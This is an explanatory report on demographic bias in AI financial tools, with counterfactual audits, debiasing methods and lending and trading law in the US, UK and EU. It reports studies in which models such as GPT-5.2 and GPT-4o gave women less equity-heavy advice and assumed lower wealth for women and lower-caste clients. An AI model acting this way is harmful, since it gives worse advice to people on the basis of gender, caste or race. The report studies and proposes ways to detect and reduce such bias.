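A woman couldn't detect a half-point penalty in her own advice, because the recommended share of wealth in equities typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points when the researchers sent the same messages five times. Over decades of advice, this random variation would largely cancel out, leaving the penalty, as happens when sentiment scores are averaged. Small shortfalls might also build up, because GPT-5.2 tended to advise on new savings and leave existing holdings alone. The experiment redrew the labels each year, so it doesn't show how much money a woman would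 lose if she were labelled as one throughout her life.

Choukhmane and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the gender label. The model may treat gender as a clue to someone's attitude to risk or the security of their job, or it may repeat stereotypes from its training data. They suggest that race labels had little effect because developers train models harder against racial differences. Such training would target explicit statements like "I am Black", so a name or a dialect might still change the advice. In the lending experiments on older models, however, stating an applicant's race produced larger gaps than names did.

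The evidence that race has no effect is also stronger for Black people than for Asian people, because the range for the Asian label reaches −0.51, almost the same as the estimate for the female label.

### What the gap could mean for savings

Suppose a man and a woman each save $6,000 at the end of every year for 40 years. Shares return 6% a year after inflation and bonds 2%, with no taxes or fees. He keeps 65% in shares, and she keeps 62.06%, 2.94 percentage points less.

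his return = 0.65 × 6% + 0.35 × 2% = 4.60%

her return = 0.6206 × 6% + 0.3794 × 2% = 4.48%

final savings = 6,000 × ((1 + return)⁴⁰ − 1) / return

He ends up with about $658,000 and she with about $639,000, roughly $18,000, or 2.8%, less. If shares returned 8%, the gap would be 4.3%, close to the figure in the simulation. If shares returned the original 6%, a lasting difference of 0.54 points, the size of the label's effect in a single year, would cost her about $3,400.

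These sums assume that shares return more than bonds. If they don't, she ends up with more money. Her portfolio is also slightly safer, so the lower total harms her only if she would have accepted the extra risk.

### Other tests of chatbots

*The Worth of a “Wo”* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) tested 33 models from five companies, changing only "man" to "woman" in the prompt. The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds than men. The gap appeared across companies and in both older and newer models, so it isn't specific to GPT-5.2. It narrowed when the prompt gave more information about the investor, but it didn't disappear.

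*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt always stated the client's tolerance for risk. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 chose among portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares for 1,000 invented clients, five times each. Risk tolerance and the time until the client needed the money affected the choices most. Gender had no detectable effect in GPT or Gemini. Claude was slightly more likely to pick a riskier portfolio for women than for men, the reverse of the usual stereotype.

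Gemini gave somewhat safer portfolios to clients who weren't white. For one client near the border between two portfolios, the estimated chance of getting the riskiest one was 36.5% if he was white and between 26.6% and 28.5% otherwise.

The evidence for both effects is weaker than it looks. The tests of individual models appear to count all 5,000 answers as separate evidence, although each model gave the same answer all five times for at least 83% of clients. If the repeats added no information, neither result would be statistically significant. Offering only three portfolios can also hide small shifts, as sentiment labels do.

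A study of seven free chatbots in August 2025 found much larger differences. According to Quartz (2026), DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds for a household led by an African American man and 30% for households led by a white man or a white woman. Meta AI gave the African American man's household the largest allocation to shares. Some other chatbots gave all three households identical advice. Because the results are so erratic, the tests would have to be repeated before anyone could attribute the differences to race. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* adds that the advice wasn't necessarily wrong, even where it varied.

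Clients can also reveal their gender without stating it. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav sent 2,400 requests to GPT-4, which is now obsolete. Each described a 30-year-old client with $150,000 to invest, and only the job and salary varied. At $76,000 a year, for example, the client was either a registered nurse or a web developer. Clients in stereotypically female jobs got less risky advice in a simpler and more patronising tone.

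However, a person's job can indicate more than their gender. A web developer may face a higher risk of redundancy than a nurse, or know more about technology companies. The test used only three pairs of jobs, and sending each request 400 times doesn't separate the effect of gender from the effects of these other differences.

### What GPT-4o assumed about Indian clients

In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about invented clients who differed in gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence. The prompts gave no financial details, so the model had to estimate each client's wealth, income and savings before and after the client followed its advice.

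GPT-4o attributed 60.1% more starting resources (wealth, savings and one month's income combined) to men than to otherwise identical women, an average of about 265,000 rupees against 165,000. The 60.1% figure is based only on the 1,404 responses to the simplest version of the test, out of 31,734 in total.

A few very large estimates, especially for older clients, account for much of the gap. The median estimate was 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, a difference of 8%. Men gained more rupees from following the advice, but women gained more relative to their starting amount, about 59% compared with 46% for men. Much of the gap in projected wealth therefore comes from the model's starting assumptions.

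The average gap fell to 2.5% when the prompt named the client's district. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when the prompt doesn't say where someone lives. But all the clients in the district test were 25, and at that age the median gap in starting resources was already zero when the prompt named no district. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for women's average starting wealth in this test, about 12,000 rupees in one table, level with men's, and about 8,200 in another. It is therefore unclear how much naming the district reduced the gap.

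Caste had a separate effect. After following the advice, clients from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, India's official terms for two historically disadvantaged groups, had about 113,000 rupees less on average than clients from the "General" category. When the prompt did not mention caste, the estimates were close to those for the General category.

The wording of the advice differed too. In one pair, the man was advised to start a monthly mutual fund investment, and the woman to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. A second model classified about 96% of the male and female pairs in the simplest test as biased. That rate is hard to interpret because Mahajan sent each prompt only once, and two answers to the same prompt would also have differed.

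The benchmark covers one model, GPT-4o, in one country. It also shows what the model assumes when given almost no information about someone's finances. The model would have to infer much less if a client stated her income and savings.

### Tailoring or discrimination

The case for using gender is that an adviser who knows little about a client has to guess what suits them. Studies often find that women are more cautious investors on average, and someone with an insecure job needs safer savings. If gender helps predict caution or job security, ignoring it could make the advice less suitable.

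But gender is a poor predictor of what any one person wants. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men want a cautious portfolio. An adviser who gives every woman a cautious portfolio and every man a bold one will be wrong about 40% of the women and half of the men. Asking each client one question about their preference would be more accurate. Choukhmane and colleagues call gender a coarse signal, and say that a model that draws such inferences should ideally disclose them so the user can correct them.

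It is also unclear whether a model should recommend more or fewer shares to a client because she is a woman. Women live longer on average, so their savings have to last longer, which is an argument for holding more shares.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* takes the stricter view that gender and ethnicity should not affect advice once the adviser knows the client's finances and goals. If a model uses gender only to fill in missing facts, the gender gap in its advice should close when the client supplies them. The gap Foltyn and Olsson found narrowed but didn't close with fuller prompts, so some of it seems to come from guesses about missing facts. The rest is hard to defend as tailoring, unless the fuller prompts still left out something relevant.

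Research on human advisers also casts doubt on the tailoring defence. In *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) gave Italian pension advisers descriptions of 25-year-old clients that differed only in gender. The advisers were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend that women invest mainly in shares, which the researchers estimate would leave women with 13.4% less at retirement. Yet the advisers didn't think the women were noticeably more cautious or less knowledgeable, and adjusting for these beliefs didn't remove the gap.

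Telling advisers about the bias removed the gap from their next recommendation. The gender gap in real clients' choices also shrank by about 60% over the following five months, which suggests the advisers weren't just trying to look fair to the researchers.

Past choices may therefore not reflect what women want. In Curi's data, areas where advisers' recommendations differed more by gender also had larger gender gaps in clients' choices. A model that learns from such data that women prefer safe investments may partly be learning what advisers told them. Advice can also be unequal in the fees it leads clients to pay. *Gender differences in financial advice*, which draws on about 27,000 real meetings, reports that advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women even after adjusting for risk.

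A client's identity can still be relevant. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes to 74% of Mahajan's Scheduled Tribe clients and 34% of General ones, which could be helpful if more Scheduled Tribe clients qualify. A client can check whether she qualifies for a scheme, but she may not notice if the advice is shaped by an assumption that she is poor.

The larger part of the gender gap that Choukhmane reports comes from what people write, so a model that ignored gender labels would still give men and women different advice if they kept asking different things. A woman who asks about debts and groceries may well need an emergency fund more than shares, but she may also have left out facts that would have changed the answer. MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where the other researchers work, suggests that people may need help to ask better financial questions.

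## Finding and reducing bias, and what it costs

A fund can test its model by building counterfactual pairs from its own news feed. It can then apply its trading rule to see whether a changed score would change a trade. However, most evidence on remedies comes from studies of other problems, such as look-ahead bias, or of general sentiment tools.

### An audit step by step

Suppose a fund scores news with a prompted model and wants to know whether an executive's gender affects what it buys.

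1. Choose the attributes to test and draw a random sample of stories the fund has already scored. Count how many mention each attribute. If only 2% contain a gendered word, even a strong reaction will change few trades.
2. Write substitutions that leave the financial facts alone. Changing "he" to "she" does this, but changing "CEO" to "assistant" doesn't. Someone should read a few hundred of the altered texts to catch mistakes such as "White Friday sales".
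3. Make a neutral change of about the same size in the same stories, such as "Tuesday" to "Wednesday". If the identity change adds a word ("autistic man"), the neutral change should too ("tall man").
4. Score every version with the prompt and settings of the live system, and score the originals twice.
5. For each kind of change, record the flip rate and the average change in score, keeping the plus or minus sign.
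6. Correct for the number of comparisons.
7. Rerun the trading rule on the altered texts and count the trades that differ.

The table shows invented results for 1,000 stories.

| Change | Labels flipped | Average change in score | Purchases (300 with the original texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 2.0% | 0.000 | 300 |
| "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" | 5.1% | +0.001 | 301 |
| "He" to "she" | 5.6% | −0.030 | 281 |

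Changing the pronoun flips only slightly more labels than changing the day, so the flip rate makes the pronoun look almost harmless, but the average score shows a clear penalty. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average is 0.15/√1,000, or about 0.005, so an average change of −0.030 is very unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation assumes one pair per story. A tester who makes seven pairs from each story should first average the results within each story, because those pairs aren't independent.

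Models can react strongly to irrelevant inputs. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models unrelated images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' stated estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good. A tester who asked only for those estimates would have missed the effect, so an audit should test the output that the fund trades on.

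The correction in step 6 matters because, among 20 comparisons with no real effect, about one will reach the 5% significance level by chance. A common method is the Holm correction. Suppose tests of four attributes give p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400. The smallest is below the first threshold of 0.05/4, or 0.0125, so it is significant. The next threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, and the procedure stops there because 0.020 is above it. Only one of the four results remains significant, although three were below 0.05.

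The count of changed trades in step 7 is fairly robust, but an estimate of lost profit is open to the usual errors of testing a strategy on past data. The test should subtract trading costs and include companies that later failed or left the market. Kong and colleagues found that only 1.2% of the 164 papers they reviewed discussed the error of leaving such companies out. In their survey of researchers and practitioners, 74% of the 50 people who answered every required question said that ready-made tools for checking financial models were scarce or non-existent, so a fund will probably have to write its own.

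### Using a small model to choose the tests

Running more than 100,000 pairs through a large model is slow and expensive, and a firm would have to repeat the test after every update. Hadj Kacem and colleagues tried to reduce the time and expense by using DistilRoBERTa, a classifier about 85 times smaller than FinMA or FinGPT, to decide which pairs to test first. DistilRoBERTa scores both texts in every pair, and the tester ranks the pairs by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of probabilities. The tester then runs the large model on the pairs with the largest distances first.

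This worked well for FinMA. The first 20% of pairs contained 73% of all its flips, and the first 40% contained 90%. With pairs in random order, those shares would be about 20% and 40%.

With FinGPT, the ranking did worse than random order at first, as the first 40% of pairs contained only about 34% of the flips. It brought a slight gain only later in the list. Starting with the pairs that had flipped DistilRoBERTa's label helped slightly with both large models. A firm can't know in advance whether its model behaves like FinMA or FinGPT, so it should first try the ranking on a random sample of pairs.

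The method also finds flips without measuring how common they are. If FinMA flips on 4% of all pairs, it flips on about 15% of the top-ranked fifth, so a firm that reported 15% as its flip rate would overstate it nearly fourfold. A random sample of 5,000 independent pairs would estimate the 4% to within about half a percentage point, without a second model. Ranking is more useful for collecting examples to study or repair. It may also favour pairs with large or clumsy edits, which change any model's output, so the firm should rank the neutral changes the same way.

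### Framing and other investor biases

An audit applies only to the prompt it used, because wording alone can change a model's assessment. For CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. The prompts covered ten investment scenarios and presented the same financial information either positively or negatively. EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026) gives an example in which a firm is described as either keeping 77% of its clients or losing 23%.

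The framing had its strongest and most consistent effects on judgements of client retention and of drawdowns, which are falls in a fund's value from its peak. CFA Institute's summary ranks these effects but gives no figures, so it is good evidence that wording matters but doesn't show how much. The study also covers only one company's models.

None of the prompts tested gender or race. Framing could still produce a demographic gap if journalists describe the same figures more negatively for some executives than for others. A fund should also repeat its audit with two or three versions of its prompt, in case a pronoun affects the model's output under one version but not another.

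Tait and Pisaneschi compared three ways to reduce framing bias. Explaining the bias to the model did little. Having a person rewrite the prompt to include both the positive and the negative view worked best. Using a separate model to detect and rewrite one-sided prompts helped in most tests and is easier to do for thousands of texts.

In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models for "financial bias" and cut it by 68% in the most biased one. An earlier version (2024) explains that the test draws on behavioural finance, the study of how investors depart from rational choice. The result is easy to misread because the 2025 abstract begins by mentioning gender, race and religion, which the study did not test. A model could become more rational by this measure and still give a company a lower score because a woman runs it.

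The 68% figure may also overstate the usual benefit for the biases Zhou and colleagues did measure. They tried four methods, and the figure is for the model with the most room to improve.

### Hiding names

Entity masking replaces names with neutral placeholders so that they can't influence the model. Glasserman and Lin, whose trading strategy mostly earned more with company names hidden, built their own masking program. It removes endings such as "Inc" from the company's official name, then searches the headline for close matches, including shortened names and initials. It also looks up up to 20 of the company's products in a Google database and hides those too, since "announces release of new iPhone" can only be about Apple. They had tried spaCy, a standard tool for finding names, but it often missed companies and removed important words.

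Hiding the names had opposite effects on how often GPT-3.5 rated headlines neutral in the two sets from 2015 to 2021. In the Thomson Reuters set, the neutral share rose from 67% to 74%. Wrong calls fell from 16.2% of headlines to 12.9%, but right calls also fell, from 17.1% to 12.8%. In the set from web searches, the neutral share fell from 63% to 45%, and wrong calls rose from 17.6% to 39.0%.

Glasserman and Lin attribute part of the better performance to overconfidence, because the names led GPT-3.5 into some costly mistakes. Their figures for single headlines give this little support. In the Thomson Reuters set, masking neutralized mistakes that had cost an average of 138 basis points, but it also neutralized slightly more correct calls, which had earned an average of 141. The higher returns must therefore come largely from how the strategy combined headlines by company and day, which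 makes it harder to predict whether another fund would gain.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that masking usually makes scores less informative. GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 earnings calls held after its training data ended and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company within a year. The table shows how much the actual chance of a downgrade rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's score.

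| What the model could read | Rise in the chance of a downgrade (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 6.1 |
| Figures and dates kept, other details hidden | 5.8 |
| Names of companies, people and nationalities kept, other details hidden | 5.8 |
| Places kept, other details hidden | 4.9 |
| All these details hidden by spaCy | 4.7 |
| Details hidden and text reworded by a language model | 4.9 |

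Wu and colleagues explain the loss with the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. This is bad news at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. With the name and number hidden, the two announcements look the same. They estimate that about three-fifths of the loss arose because the model judged the same passage differently, and the rest because it relied on different passages.

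Wu's team found a similar loss when they used sentiment scores to explain share returns, for both calls and news headlines. This conflicts with Glasserman and Lin's result, perhaps because newer models are less affected by a name, or because Wu's team hid much more of the text. spaCy marked about 19% of it to be hidden, including every figure.

A fund worried about demographic bias can hide names and leave the figures in. The second row of the table is closest to what it needs, and the loss there was only 0.3 points. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Glasserman and Lin measured whether hiding the names reduced any gap between groups, so the benefit for fairness is plausible but untested.

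When Wu and colleagues asked the model about ten separate credit risks, masking the transcripts with spaCy also raised the estimated risk for most of them, and nine of the ten differences were significant after the Holm correction. A fund that starts masking would therefore have to reset its cut-offs. It would also need to mask consistently. If the software recognised "Smith" more reliably than "Okafor", it would hide some executives' names and leave others visible, which could create a new gap between groups.

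### Why a hidden name can still be readable

One of Glasserman and Lin's masked headlines still mentions the video game "Halo Infinite", so any model that has learned to link the game to Microsoft can identify the company. In another, they masked AMD's name but left that of Xilinx, the company AMD was in talks to merge with.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of transcripts after spaCy had masked them. They then tried a stricter method, in which one model hides identifying details and a second tries to guess the company and date. If the second model succeeds, the first rewords the text and the second guesses again, for up to three rounds. This cut the share of companies identified to 9%, but the scores were about as uninformative as with spaCy.

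Dates can be even easier to recover. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a recent model, gpt-6-luna, read economic summaries with the dates removed and named the exact month 81% of the time, because the prices, policy settings and headlines revealed it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites earlier work in which masking also failed to stop a model from recalling past economic figures.

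Masking worked much better in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which tested trading agents with share tickers and dates replaced by aliases. Ten attempts to undo the masking recovered both the ticker and the date in at most 1.5% of cases. Requiring both to be correct explains part of the difference.

These tests all cover companies and dates, but people can be recognised from context too. Standard name-finding software doesn't treat pronouns as names, so "Maria Lopez said she expects growth" becomes "PERSON_1 said she expects growth", which still reveals her gender. Even without the pronoun, a story may mention maternity leave or call someone the first woman to run the company. Removing the obvious signs of gender leaves the others in place, as happened when Hard Debiasing removed the gender direction from word vectors.

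A fund can check its masking by having a model guess each executive's gender from the masked text. The sample should contain equal numbers of men and women, because if 90% of the executives were men, a model that always guessed "man" would be right 90% of the time without using any clues in the text.

Another approach is to replace details instead of blanking them. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) takes similar details from another text, which keeps the sentence natural. But a new name would bring its own gender and origin, so the fund would have to draw names from the same mix for every company, or the swaps could add bias.

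### Retraining on both versions

A developer can also train the model on counterfactual pairs, made by copying each labelled sentence that mentions a person, changing the gender and keeping the label. Suppose 40 training sentences mention a woman and 12 of them (30%) are negative, while 400 mention a man and 48 (12%) are negative. After copying, each gender appears in 440 sentences, 60 of them negative. The pronoun no longer helps predict the label, so training on these sentences doesn't push the model to lower the score for "she".

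Retraining a small classifier such as FinBERT this way takes little compute, but users of a commercial model usually can't do it. The method also covers only the words the developer thought to change. Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, add that it works less well if the training texts differ from those the model later scores. None of the studies here measured how it affects the bias or accuracy of a financial sentiment model.

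When labels are based on share prices, a gender-swapped copy of a text keeps the original's label. If a company's shares fell because investors disliked its appointment of a woman, the copy about a man is also labelled negative. The model then treats both versions alike, but it may rate all new appointments slightly too low.

### Correcting the score afterwards

Yeganegi and colleagues leave the model alone and correct its output. They score three versions of each text (the original, one with the gender swapped and one with neutral words) and take a weighted average. Without a reason to trust one version more, each gets a third of the weight:

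corrected score = (original + swapped + neutral) / 3

In the Halden Motors example, the headline scored 0.40 with "he" and 0.29 with "she". If a neutral version scored 0.36, the corrected score would be 0.35 whichever pronoun the journalist used. The correction removes the effect of the pronoun completely, as long as the original and swapped versions have equal weights. It doesn't remove the effect of other clues to gender, including names, which the method deliberately leaves unchanged.

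They also propose an index of bias:

bias index = |original − neutral| + |swapped − neutral|

For Halden this is 0.04 + 0.07, or 0.11. The index can mislead, because the neutral word may have a sentiment of its own. In one of their tests, the word-list tool SentimentR gave −0.20 to both "My wife is in an earthquake" and "My husband is in an earthquake", but 0.04 to the version with "spouse". The index was 0.49, although the scores for "wife" and "husband" were the same. The correction then needlessly moved both scores to −0.12. Some of their neutral words are also very rare, such as "pibling" for an aunt or uncle.

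Averaging the scores of only the original and swapped versions would avoid this and still give men and women the same score. It would need two runs of the model instead of three, and only for texts that contain a gendered word. In their sample, 137 of the 10,053 posts about an earthquake in Morocco contained one. The share is probably higher in business news that quotes executives.

Yeganegi and colleagues tested five general sentiment tools and found little gender bias in any of them on these posts. They write that the correction doesn't make the models less useful, but they didn't check the corrected scores against correct labels, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. One tool, VADER, scored almost perfectly on the bias index because it rated every post neutral. A fund should check accuracy alongside any measure of bias.

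### Choosing a smaller model

Hadj Kacem and colleagues suggest using small classifiers because they flipped far less often than the two large models. The small classifiers are modestly less accurate on plain news sentences, and the gap is larger on social media. A fund that switches models should still repeat the whole audit, since a low flip rate doesn't rule out a steady shift in scores.

### What human reviewers can add

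The most effective rewriting in CFA Institute's study happened before the model answered. Few firms could have reviewers check the score of every story afterwards. At two minutes each, checking 3,000 stories a day would take 100 hours. If a fund's reviewer checks only the stories where swapping the gender would change a trade, and these make up 1% of the total, the work takes an hour a day.

Reviewers have biases too, as the Italian pension advisers did, though telling them about the gap helped. Models may be less biased than people in some tasks. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles. They found no evidence of the gender discrimination that other research has found in human advice. Foltyn and Olsson did find a small gap, which a test with 64 profiles might miss.

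A reviewer who sees the executive's name and the model's score may agree with a biased score. It would be safer to show the reviewer the story without the name or score, ask for a rating, and then compare that rating with the model's score. The fund could also include some stories that the swap didn't affect, to learn how often its reviewers disagree with the model when gender plays no part.

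## What law and supervisors require

Whether using a biased score breaks the law depends on what a firm uses it for. Suppose a model lowers a score because a text says "she". A bank that refuses the woman a loan because of that score may be breaking discrimination law, but a fund that decides not to buy shares in the company she runs is probably not breaking any law.

Discrimination laws cover particular relationships, such as those between lender and borrower or employer and employee. A fund that trades on a stock exchange usually buys from other investors and has no dealings with the company or its chief executive, so these laws don't usually cover its trades. Trading rules do apply to the fund, but they protect markets and the fund's clients.

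### Loan applicants in the United States

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex, as when a lender charges Black applicants more because they are Black. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. A model that gives lower scores to loan applications written in the applicant's second language could be an example.

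The main federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. It doesn't cover disability, though the Fair Housing Act does for mortgages.

From 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, referred to an "effects test" for disparate impact. Suppose a lender's text model approves 60% of applicants born in the United States and 45% of those born abroad. An applicant would first have to show that the model caused the gap. The lender could then defend the model by showing that it met a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. The applicant could still win by showing that a less discriminatory model would have met that need about as well.

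The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed this test. Its final rule, published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July, states that ECOA doesn't allow disparate impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell, a law firm, the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change, links the rule to an April 2025 presidential order that told agencies to drop disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

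The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate rather than on the customer's impression. A bank's chatbot that gave colder answers to people who wrote in a dialect would therefore be harder to challenge.

Disparate impact claims are still possible under other laws. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, so mortgage applicants like those in Bowen's and Agarwal's experiments can bring claims that car loan applicants may not be able to. Some states also have their own laws. New Jersey, for example, adopted rules in December 2025 that cover disparate impact in lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts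 may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

The change matters for language models because disparate treatment usually involves some intention. If a model has learned to recommend higher interest rates for people with certain names, the lender can argue that nobody intended it. Under the effects test, that argument was irrelevant. A lender that found the problem in an audit and kept using the model would have a weaker defence, so lenders have a reason to avoid audits.

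Applicants also have a right to specific reasons for a refusal, so a US lender couldn't lawfully give only the unexplained "Other" that one of Agarwal's models often produced.

### Loan applicants in Europe

The UK's Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, including credit. It covers characteristics including sex, disability and race, which it defines to include nationality. It bans direct discrimination (the closest British equivalent of disparate treatment) and indirect discrimination (disparate impact). For direct discrimination, courts consider why someone was treated worse, and a good motive is no defence. A British bank whose model reacted to an applicant's name would find it harder than an American bank to argue that it meant no harm.

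UK financial firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, FCA rules that require them to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) takes this to mean that firms should not use AI in ways that embed bias and give some groups worse outcomes, unless they can justify the difference objectively. The Duty could therefore cover differences between groups that the Equality Act doesn't protect, such as people who write poorly.

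EU law already bans race and sex discrimination in services. The AI Act will add duties for lenders and their suppliers, because it classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as "high-risk". Developers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess how such a system affects applicants' fundamental rights before they first use it.

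These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026.

The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. Comparing a model's error rates for different ethnic groups requires data on people's ethnicity, unlike tests that swap "he" for "she" in a text. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment extends the legal basis for using it to detect bias.

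Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, an AI system stays in the credit category even if an employee approves each decision. Programs that together influence a decision about a person count as a single system. So if a bank fed news sentiment into a personal credit score, the sentiment model would probably become part of a high-risk system, even though the same model would not be high-risk in a trading firm.

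### Companies that borrow

The draft guidelines exclude systems that assess only companies from the AI Act's credit rules. They also exclude assessments of an owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The rules would therefore not apply to the model in the Halden Motors example, where a bank reviewed the carmaker's loan because a headline said "she".

American law gives Halden more protection here. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans to businesses, and Regulation B's official commentary extends its ban on discrimination to the protected characteristics of a company's officers. A bank that cut Halden's credit because a woman ran the company would be breaking the law.

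British law is less certain. In *EAD Solicitors v Abrams* (2015), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a company can claim discrimination when it suffers because of the protected characteristic of someone associated with it. The case concerned a man's age and his membership of a law firm. Nobody seems to have tried the argument against a bank's AI model.

### Investment advice and bank accounts

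In the UK, the Equality Act and the Consumer Duty cover investment advice as well as loans. An adviser whose software recommended fewer shares for women than for men with the same finances and goals could breach both.

A woman in the United States has less protection against sex discrimination when she asks for financial advice than when she asks for a loan. ECOA covers only credit, and Section 1981, the main federal law against discrimination in private contracts, covers race but not sex. Some state laws offer broader protection, such as California's Unruh Act, which bans sex discrimination by businesses in general. Federal rules also require brokers and advisers to act in the client's best interest, so a client could argue that the advice didn't suit her. She would struggle to prove this from a difference as small as the one in Choukhmane's experiment.

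The AI Act doesn't list investment advice as high-risk. Advisers in the EU still have to check that a recommendation suits the client's finances, goals and tolerance for risk. That check is unlikely to expose a small gender gap, because portfolios with 62% and 65% in shares could both suit the same person.

These investment rules were written for regulated advisers, but many people now ask a general chatbot instead. Whether the chatbot's developer needs a licence depends on where regulators draw the line between information and advice. In the UK, the FCA plans to review that line. The review is expected within three to six months of July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

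Searches for negative news can lead a bank to refuse or close someone's account. The UK Equality Act applies when a bank refuses an account. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally doesn't, because a current account is not a loan. The credit category in the EU AI Act probably doesn't either, since the software is used to find links to crime, not to estimate whether someone will repay.

### Rules that apply to trading models

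The EU's main rules on automated trading are in MiFID II (its law on securities markets) and RTS 6 (a detailed regulation). They apply when a computer decides whether, when or at what price to trade, with little or no human involvement. The firm must also control any sentiment model that feeds such a system.

ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing in February to make national supervision of these systems more consistent. The briefing isn't binding, but lawyers at CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advise firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. A firm that trades on sentiment scores would have to do the following:

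- test the system before using it, to check that it won't disrupt the market or help anyone abuse it
- test again after a material change, such as replacing FinBERT with a larger model, and record what changed and when
- review and validate its trading systems every year
- make sure that its compliance staff understand, at least in general terms, how the algorithms work

High-frequency traders also have to keep detailed records of their orders.

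A system that bought fewer shares in companies run by women could pass all these tests. It wouldn't flood the market with orders or mislead other traders, and the firm could conclude in its annual review that the system worked as designed. The records would help an investigator only if the firm had also kept the texts and scores behind each order.

Even these tests don't apply to many sentiment models. RTS 6 doesn't require firms to test an algorithm that only suggests trades for people to place by hand, which is roughly how many asset managers use sentiment scores. Fund managers that trade through a broker may also fall outside the MiFID II rules.

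Algorithmic trading with AI is not high-risk under the AI Act, according to Linklaters' summary of the ESMA briefing. The Commission's draft guidelines also treat stock trading as a non-essential service, unlike mortgages and basic bank accounts (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026).

The UK kept trading rules similar to the EU's after it left, and the FCA reviewed firms' controls in August 2025. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) identifies three risks that could lead to enforcement: abusive strategies, collusive or correlated behaviour, and rapid amplification of market stress. Correlated behaviour could matter if many firms traded on the same biased scores, but the concern would be market stability, not the companies harmed by the bias. WilmerHale also warns that firms can't defend themselves by saying they couldn't explain a model.

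Market abuse rules apply whatever technology a trader uses. Market manipulation includes planting a false story to trigger other firms' sentiment models, but not sincerely undervaluing a company because a woman runs it.

According to WilmerHale, an unfair model could get a trading firm into trouble if the firm misleads customers by overstating how accurate, neutral or fair its AI is. This risk would apply to a fund that advertised "unbiased AI stock selection" without testing for bias, but not to one that made no such claim.

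### What an executive could do

An executive whose company gets an unfairly low sentiment score has few legal options against the funds that use it. If her board dismissed her because of the score, she might have a discrimination claim against her employer. She would have to show that her sex affected the score and that the score affected the board's decision, but the evidence about how the score was produced would be in a third party's model.

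A company may have a better claim when it deals directly with an investor. If an American company offered new shares privately to a fund, and the fund refused to buy them because of the founder's race, the company might be able to sue under Section 1981. That law does not cover refusals based on the founder's sex.

Under European data protection law, an executive can also ask a fund what personal data it holds about her and object to some uses of it. This may achieve little, because the fund could reply that the sentiment score describes the company rather than her. The law also restricts fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and a decision to sell some shares would rarely have such effects.

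The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice. A program that labels a chief executive's tone of voice on an earnings call as "fear" therefore looks high-risk from December 2027, even if a trader uses it. A program that only labels the transcript "negative" doesn't appear to fall into this category. The Commission made the same distinction in its February 2025 guidelines on the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, explaining that sentiment analysis of written text doesn't use biometric data.

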